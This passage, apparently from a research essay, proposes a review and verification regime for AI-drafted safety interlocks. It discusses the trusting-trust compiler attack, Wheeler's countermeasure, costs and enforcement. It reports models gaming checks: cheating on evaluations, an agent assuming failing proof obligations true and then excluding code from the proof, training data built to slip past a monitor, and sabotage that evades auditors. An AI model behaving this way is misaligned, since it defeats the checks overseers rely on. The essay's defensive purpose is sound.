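There are good reasons to think ordinary error matters more than sabotage. Wrong drafts are common and well measured, while a planted flaw requires several unlikely things to happen together. The model would have to be disposed to make the mechanism fail, recognise what it was drafting, and produce a flaw that survives every later check. The system running years later would also have to benefit from the flaw. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive bad aims that the company doesn't know about. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases involving both overreach and deception, but none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence. A team that spends its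 limited time looking for sabotage may also miss ordinary mistakes such as a misplaced bracket.

People who think engineers must assume deliberate flaws can accept most of this and still disagree, because they care more about consequences than frequency. To use invented numbers, suppose an accidental fault that survives checking would disable the cutoff in one emergency in 100, while a deliberate flaw would disable it every time because its author chose it for that purpose. Deliberate flaws would then add as much risk as accidental faults even if they were 100 times rarer. The gap is smaller if an intruder looks for accidental faults to exploit, but the example shows why a low error count isn't enough.

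They can also question the reassuring evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it lists as a limitation of the report that the models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. METR reviewed that part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the report. The absence of deliberate flaws from lists of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful one might go undetected.

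Developers can't rule out bad aims in a model just by inspecting its training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model for training data that would teach a small research model to misbehave but still get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, since Claude could practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of several defences. The result is still a reason not to treat clean-looking training data as proof that a drafting model is trustworthy.

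Reviewers are also unreliable at spotting sabotage. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a test on 11 research codebases that people or models had sabotaged. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5, meaning it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one about 77% of the time. People working with AI help did slightly worse.

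Much of the known misbehaviour falls between honest error and sabotage. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports some cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. These results don't mean that models want to free other AI systems, but a model that makes a test pass without fixing the timer leaves a fault that the test can't detect, much as a saboteur would.

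Accidental errors and shortcuts probably account for nearly all the flaws in AI-drafted mechanisms today, but it would be unwise to design a constraint mechanism on that assumption. Even if the drafting model has no aims of its own, an intruder who can alter its instructions or the documents it reads could plant a flaw.

### Subverted compilers

Careful reading of the source code is no longer enough once engineers allow for deliberate flaws. Ken Thompson explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. His example was the C compiler for Unix, the operating system he had helped create. The compiler, which turns C source code into instructions a processor can run, was itself written in C, so engineers used the existing compiler to build each new version.

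Suppose an attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change. So the attacker makes a second change, which causes the compiler to insert both changes whenever it recognises that it is compiling its own source. After building this compiler once, the attacker restores the original source. The login program and the compiler both have clean source, but every compiler that engineers build with the subverted one is subverted too.

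Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that the same attack could work at lower levels, down to a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect. Even if engineers reviewed every line of the interlock's firmware and proved it correct, a subverted compiler could still produce a program that ignores a lapse of permission. To cover this case, the proof would have to be about the compiled program.

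In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) answered Thompson with a test that checks a suspect compiler, A, using a second, unrelated compiler, T.

1. The engineer uses T to compile A's source code. The result, B, contains different instructions from A because T translates code in its own way. But it has the same source, so it should do the same job.
2. The engineer uses B to compile A's source code again, which gives C.
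3. The engineer compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, a correct copy of the same compiler would produce A from A's source. B is such a copy, so C and A should be identical. If A contains a hidden addition, C won't have it, because neither T nor A's source does, and comparing A with C will reveal the difference. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier work.

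Wheeler's test depends on several assumptions. Compiling the same source twice has to give the same result, so engineers must first remove things like time stamps. T may have bugs or even hidden additions, as long as they don't affect the compilation of A. For AI-drafted tools, an old compiler that predates language models would be a good choice for T, since no drafting model could have influenced it. The computer that makes the comparison also has to be trustworthy. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source. Wheeler's test makes this reading worthwhile because it addresses Thompson's argument that reading the source is pointless on its own.

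The test only partly applies to chips. Two design tools will usually turn the interlock's RTL into different arrangements of logic gates, so a bit-by-bit comparison would fail even if neither tool had been compromised. Engineers can instead use an equivalence checker from another supplier to confirm that the gates do what the RTL describes. This check doesn't show that the factory built the chip to match that gate design.

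Engineers also cannot apply the test to the drafting model, because retraining it with different software would produce a model that doesn't match the original. Even a perfect match would only show that the model came from its training data, and data that looks harmless can still teach a model something harmful.

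## What review and verification regime would fit?

A team can't show that its drafting model is trustworthy, so its review regime has to work even if the model is untrustworthy. Most of the nine steps below come from avionics, where the authorities already let engineers draft with any tool as long as they check the result. But avionics safety rules are based on the assumption that everyone involved wants the device to work, and they predate AI checkers trained on much of the same text as the drafting model. Where those rules fall short, the steps rely on experiments or inference.

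### From the hazard to the specification

How much checking the interlock needs depends on what happens if it fails. If staff could open a breaker by hand in time, a failure might be serious without being catastrophic. If the interlock is the last safeguard against an AI system that could cause deaths, it needs level A. Avionics rules allow lower levels for two independent safeguards, but the team shouldn't use those lower levels if one model drafted both safeguards or if both rely on the same signature algorithm.

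The interlock can also cut the power when nothing is wrong. That usually only costs money, so the interlock can switch the rack off whenever its inputs make no sense. Designers of flight controls don't have that option, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The team does have to check that nobody's safety depends on the rack, as it might if the rack served a hospital.

People should write down the hazards and top requirements themselves and sign them, though they can still use a model as a critic. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes directing AI agents, over five weeks, from application code to a chip design ready for manufacture. In this method, a person writes the objective in prose, and a hostile review looks for contradictions and gaps. The person then answers questions in a recorded interview to settle what the words mean.

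The interlock's original sentence is ambiguous, so its engineers should make a table showing what happens in each of the eight combinations of lapsed permission, excess power and service mode. The power goes off in five of them: the four where permission has lapsed, and the one where power is over the limit, permission is current and service mode is off. Anyone can check the table without knowing a formal language, and whoever fills it in has to decide what should happen if permission lapses during service mode.

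A model that hasn't seen the design then turns the table into formal properties and tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested this approach on three small services, one of them for booking rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the services and its own tests, which caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults on average. A fresh copy that wrote its first tests from the specification alone, before seeing the code, caught 95.4%. It also noticed two points that the researchers had deliberately left open, each in at least three of five runs, while the original copy noticed neither.

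This evidence is modest because all the programs the model wrote were correct, so the study had no natural faults to find, and both sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 planted faults.

Sion and April also propose that a person approve a "verification contract" before anyone writes code, though their experiment didn't test this. For each requirement, the contract lists the claims to demonstrate and the evidence that will count. The interlock's contract might require a proof that the relay opens whenever permission lapses, in every mode, along with timed trials on the real board. Changing the contract later should take the same signatures as changing the requirement. Hickey's agents worked under a similar rule that barred them from weakening a statement to make a proof succeed.

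For every file, the team records the model and version that drafted it, the instructions and documents the model received, and the person who checked the result. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* calls for similar records of models and prompts. The main Rust compiler project labels AI-written code "ai-assisted", according to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*. If someone discovers that a model often leaves out edge detectors, the interlock's team can look up every circuit that model drafted. The record also helps the team keep the model that will run on the rack, and its close relatives, from drafting the device that limits it.

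### Checking, proving and rebuilding

An AI reviewer should start without the author's conversation, reasoning or tests, and the drafting agent shouldn't decide when the review happens. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check an agent can skip isn't reliable, so they gave developers at AUMOVIO a checking tool to run themselves. In a two-week pilot, the nine developers reported using it more than the tools for generating and editing code, and they also ran it on their own code. The pilot shows that developers will use such a tool, but not how many errors it catches.

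Whether the reviewer should be a different model is less clear. In Sion and April's experiment, a verifier from another company caught 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the tests written by the model that wrote the code. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so the second may have been weaker at the task. It also measured oversights, not sabotage. A model that had deliberately planted a flaw might not report it when reviewing the same code, so a constraint mechanism should get a reviewer from another company as well as the fresh copy. At level A, a person should also read every artifact before looking at the AI's comments.

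The checks can be faulty too. Sion and April counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid, then found that their own test program had run 282 of them incorrectly. Before they corrected this, the combined set of tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. After the correction, it would still have done so in 8. The interlock's team can test its checks by running them on a correct version and on versions with the bracket error, the stuck timer and the mishandled −1. If the checks pass a faulty version or reject the correct one, the team repairs them before using them on the real draft.

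Three of the interlock's properties deserve a proof:

- Once permission has been absent for 500 ms, the relay command is "open" on the next clock tick, in every mode.
- The firmware raises `valid` only if the signature library returns exactly 1 and the sequence number is new.
- Nothing can change the stored power limit except the code that has just checked a message.

Proved software still needs other checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents writing security software in SPARK, whose prover established all 49,280 facts it had to check. Published test values still showed that an encryption routine worked correctly only at its smallest setting, and a trial connection to an independent program showed that another program swapped two fields when deriving a key. At one point an agent removed failing checks by telling the prover to assume they were true. After Philipp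 banned this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. A person should therefore read the full list of what the interlock's proofs assume or leave out, and the team should test the signature check with the authority's own sending software.

On an emulator, testers can combine thousands of faults, such as a stuck `valid` wire and a chip that resets every 400 ms. They can also start the sequence number just below its maximum, so a fault that would normally take seven weeks to appear shows up in seconds. On the real board, they lower the supply voltage, stop the clock, hold the relay's contacts shut and time the cutoff with separate equipment. People who had no part in the design then try to defeat it.

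Next, the team applies Wheeler's test to the firmware's compiler and runs another supplier's equivalence checker on the circuit. Such checks can leave much of a chip unproved. In the version of Hickey's project submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and agents wrote ordinary RTL for the other 614. The interlock's timer needs only about 20 memory cells, so its team could aim to cover them all with proofs.

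An outside body then decides whether the evidence is good enough. It needs the eight-row table, the properties, the drafting records, all the test results and a list of what nobody has checked. Sion and April recommend a separate verdict for each requirement rather than an overall score, because there is no established way to combine such different evidence into one number. Acceptance covers one exact version of the interlock, and any change to that version reopens the decision.

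In the table, "inference" marks steps that seem to follow from the evidence but that no rule or experiment prescribes in this form.

| Step | Basis | Error it targets | Evidence for it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign a level | Avionics rules | Too little checking of a dangerous part | The safety record of airliners, which has other causes too | Wrong assumptions about the consequences, as with MCAS |
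| 2. Have people own the hazards and top requirements | Avionics rules, with the eight-row table as inference | A device that does the wrong thing | The best of nine models chose the right safety level for 53% of car hazards | Hazards that nobody thinks of |
| 3. Write specifications without sight of the code | Experiments | Tests and properties that copy a fault in the design | Sion and April's fresh verifier caught 95.4% of planted faults, against 85.1% for the author's tests | A misreading of the requirement |
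| 4. Record which model drafted what | Inference from avionics configuration control | Unchecked drafts, and one model's repeated mistakes | No measurements | AI use that nobody discloses |
| 5. Verify every output independently | Avionics rules and experiments | Ordinary drafting errors | Most AI reviewers missed at most 3.5% of faulty small circuits, but the best missed 45% of wrong patches that had passed tests | Mistakes that author and checker share |
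| 6. Prove the key properties | Avionics rules allow it, and the choice of properties is inference | Failures in rare states or on rare inputs | Proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries | A wrong property, or a physical fault |
| 7. Test on emulated and real hardware | Avionics rules and experiments | Wrong pins, scaling, timing or parts | A fifth of compiled programs failed on emulated hardware | Combinations that nobody tries |
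| 8. Rebuild with separate tools | Inference from Wheeler's method | Faulty or subverted build tools | Wheeler's demonstrations on four compilers | Flaws in the source, or changes at the factory |
| 9. Have an outside body accept the evidence | Avionics rules | Pressure on the team to approve its own work | Long use in aviation, with no measured effect | Anything the body doesn't hear about |

### How the work scales

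A tool that only graphs a rack's temperature doesn't need all nine steps. The work grows with how much people rely on the mechanism.

| | Temperature monitor | Computation meter that a regulator relies on | Last-resort cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely level | D | B or C | A |
| Review | A person checks the tests, and nobody has to read the code | An AI reviewer and a person check everything | Two AI reviewers from different companies, and a person who reads first |
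| Proof | None | The count never goes down, and only the meter can sign it | All three interlock properties |
| Hardware tests | Emulator and a short trial | Emulator and real board | Both, plus attacks by outsiders |
| Rebuilding | Ordinary build | Firmware | Firmware and circuit |
| Acceptance | The team | The regulator samples the evidence | An outside body, before use and after every change |

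The assurance level greatly affects the effort required. According to industry figures for DO-178B, an engineer produces 25 to 64 lines of code per day at level D, but only 3 to 12 at level A. At the level A rate, 500 lines of interlock firmware would take 42 to 167 engineer-days. If the designers added 50,000 lines of networking and menu code and couldn't isolate it from the cutoff, the work would take roughly 20 to 70 person-years.

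Keeping the mechanism small probably saves more work than drafting it faster. Service mode is the best part to remove, since its only purpose is to let technicians exceed the power limit. The authority could instead send a higher limit for the duration of a load test. The interlock would then cut the power whenever permission lapses or power exceeds the limit. This would remove an exception that could be misread and a service key that could be stolen.

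Slowing the clock to 1 kHz would also help, because the timer would count to 500 instead of 500,000 and a simulator could go through every state in moments. Logging could run on a separate processor that reads from the interlock but can't write to it, and might then stay at level D. The signature check is harder to shrink, so an established library with published proofs is a better choice than a new draft.

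### Cost, reviewers and changing models

One objection to this regime is that it takes too long. A level A fly-by-wire project that ended in 2017 took 4.5 years and about 270,000 hours to produce about 170,000 lines of code, or roughly five lines per person per working day. It took about 40% more work than its managers had estimated. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification, so even if a model wrote all the code, most of the work would probably remain.

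*Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (Hilderman, 2014) gives a much lower figure of 20–40% for how much DO-178B raised certification costs. But Hilderman's company sells certification services, and the percentage depends on how careful a developer already was.

AI is also making some kinds of verification much cheaper. Philipp reports that three SPARK modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. One of them took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp puts the overall saving at 20 to 40 times, but the estimate rests on this single comparison and covers only proofs that the code has no run-time errors.

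Larger proofs show a similar change. People spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, including the time they spent building tools. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the xv6 proof cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. That proof took 102 calendar days. *SafeJIT* (2026), which describes a verified engine that compiles programs as they run, reports 29 days for its proof but warns that calendar days aren't person-years. Even if both xv6 researchers worked on nothing else, though, they spent about seven months of labour between them.

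None of these projects went through certification, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of hazard analysis or physical tests. For a 500-line interlock, the remaining human work would perhaps take a few months, which is little per rack if the design goes into 10,000 racks.

Delay can itself be dangerous, because a cutoff that arrives two years late protects nobody during those two years. The team could install an FPGA version early as an extra safeguard that nobody yet relies on, and move the design into silicon only after acceptance.

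It may be harder to find qualified reviewers than to fund them. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), who work on car software at Nvidia, describe the problem there in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*. Comparing thousands of documents means checking tens of millions of pairs, which they estimate would take tens of thousands of engineer-days by hand.

People can't do that much reading, so the regime has to reduce it. In Hickey's method, a person reads a simplified version of each theorem, and nobody reads the proofs. Lean proves that the simplified version follows from the full theorem, so the claim a person reads may be weaker than what was proved, but never stronger. This method needs fewer reviewers, but at least one has to understand formal statements, and Hickey is a specialist. The interlock is easier to review because much of the essential reading is a table with eight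 rows. For large systems, the shortage of reviewers remains a serious problem.

Frequent model updates are less of a problem under this regime because approval applies to each artifact rather than to the model that drafted it. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. Nobody measured this, but the same prover and tests checked both models' work.

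Model updates matter more for reviewers and attackers. When the team changes its reviewing model, it should repeat the trial on known faulty versions. A new model might find a way around an interlock that has passed every test. Acceptance should therefore expire after a year or two unless outsiders have attacked the device again with current models.

### Is a ban on AI drafting safer?

The case for banning AI drafting is unusually strong for constraint mechanisms. An engineer can write a small cutoff by hand in a few weeks, so AI drafting saves little. A ban would also remove the most direct way for a model to plant a flaw in a device meant to limit it or related models, and reviewers wouldn't face AI drafts that look finished when they aren't.

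A ban on AI drafting is hard to enforce when four in five embedded developers in one survey already use AI tools. Some would probably keep using them secretly, and the team would lose its record of what the models drafted. A hand-written interlock may also depend on a compiler or library that contains AI-written code. People's drafts have errors too, and a team may check a draft less if it trusts it because a person wrote it. No study has compared the faults left in certified products drafted with and without AI.

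The existing bans mostly had other motives. The compiler project GCC banned AI-generated contributions in July 2026. Slashdot reports that the limit applies to copyright-significant material, which suggests a legal reason. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* says contributors can still use AI to find bugs and review patches. The same article reports that members of the code-hosting site Codeberg voted to ban projects built mostly from AI-generated code, citing low-effort contributions and the load that AI crawlers put on their servers.

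Rust took a middle course in its LLM policy, which Nelson (2026) explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. According to *It's FOSS*, a reviewer must agree to AI-written code in advance, and both the author and the reviewer must understand it.

NASA comes closest to a ban on safety grounds. It recommends limiting AI to uses that aren't safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. That guidance is mainly about AI running inside a system.

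A partial ban on AI makes sense for the interlock. The RTL that decides whether the relay opens is only a few dozen lines, which a person can write in a day or two, so the team loses very little by not having AI write it. Models can then try to break that code, write additional tests and search for proofs. For the rest of the firmware, independent checking probably matters more than who wrote the first draft.

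### Other published proposals

Several researchers and engineers have proposed regimes, and they disagree most about how much people still need to read. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, have a language model draft code and a chain of formal modelling tools check it, so that the developer never reads the formal models. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, goes further and would use AI for design, code, tests and review in cars, with very little human intervention.

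| Proposal | What decides whether a draft passes | What people do | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sion and April | A separate verifier's evidence, then a person | Approve the contract and the release | Three small services, without contracts or release reports |
| Hickey | Lean's kernel and equivalence checks | State what they want and read what Lean has proved | One modest chip, by a specialist |
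| Philipp | A prover, published test values and trial connections | Direct the agents and review specifications | Nearly 78,000 lines of security software, including prototypes |
| Di Miscio and Saracino | A person, with help from an AI reviewer | Make every decision | A tool for reviewing Nvidia's software requirements |
| Wei and Zhu | Formal modelling tools | State their intent | AI-written Java |
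| Slotosch | AI review, static analysis and code coverage | As little as possible | No practical trial |

Slotosch's toolchain would be risky for the interlock, because the drafted service-mode rule could pass AI review, static analysis and code coverage. Wei and Zhu's tools check the code against formal models that the developer never reads, so a mistake in those models could go unnoticed.

Di Miscio and Saracino would introduce AI as a reviewer first and let it generate work only after it has proved reliable. They accept more false alarms to miss fewer defects, and they don't let the tool's findings be the only evidence that requirements are adequate. Starting with review makes sense for a team that hasn't begun drafting with AI. Many teams already have, and they more urgently need to put people in charge of the requirements and keep the checks independent of the author.

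Thomas and Wagner offer a refinement that would fit any of these regimes. They classify each use of a language model by its autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is, whereas avionics levels reflect only impact. Under their scheme, a 20-cell timer that an engineer can read in full might need fewer extra precautions than a large program with the same impact.

### Who could enforce it

The FAA and EASA have power over how aircraft manufacturers work because an airline can't put a new aircraft into service without the authority's approval. Neither agency has that power over a cutoff in a data centre. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but it regulates AI systems, and ordinary interlock firmware probably isn't one, even if a model drafted every line. In the US, the Commerce Department might be able to include assurance requirements when it defines an acceptable mechanism,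 but only if Congress passes the Chip Security Act.

Until then, enforcement depends on organisations that can refuse to buy, approve or connect something. A company that buys AI servers could withhold payment until an outside party accepts them, and NASA can apply its guidance to its own projects.

The authority that sends the interlock's permission messages would have the most direct leverage. It could address each message to a particular interlock and send none to interlocks that haven't passed, so the racks they control wouldn't run. But this works only if operators have to use an interlock, because a rack without one needs no permission.

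Whoever enforces the regime needs enough skill and information to disagree with the maker. EASA advises aviation authorities to consider what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may need independent assessment. The FAA's engineers lacked that kind of information about MCAS. For the interlock, the outside body should be able to take any unit from the production line and run its own tests. That body's income shouldn't depend on the maker or the rack's owner, since either might prefer a lenient verdict.
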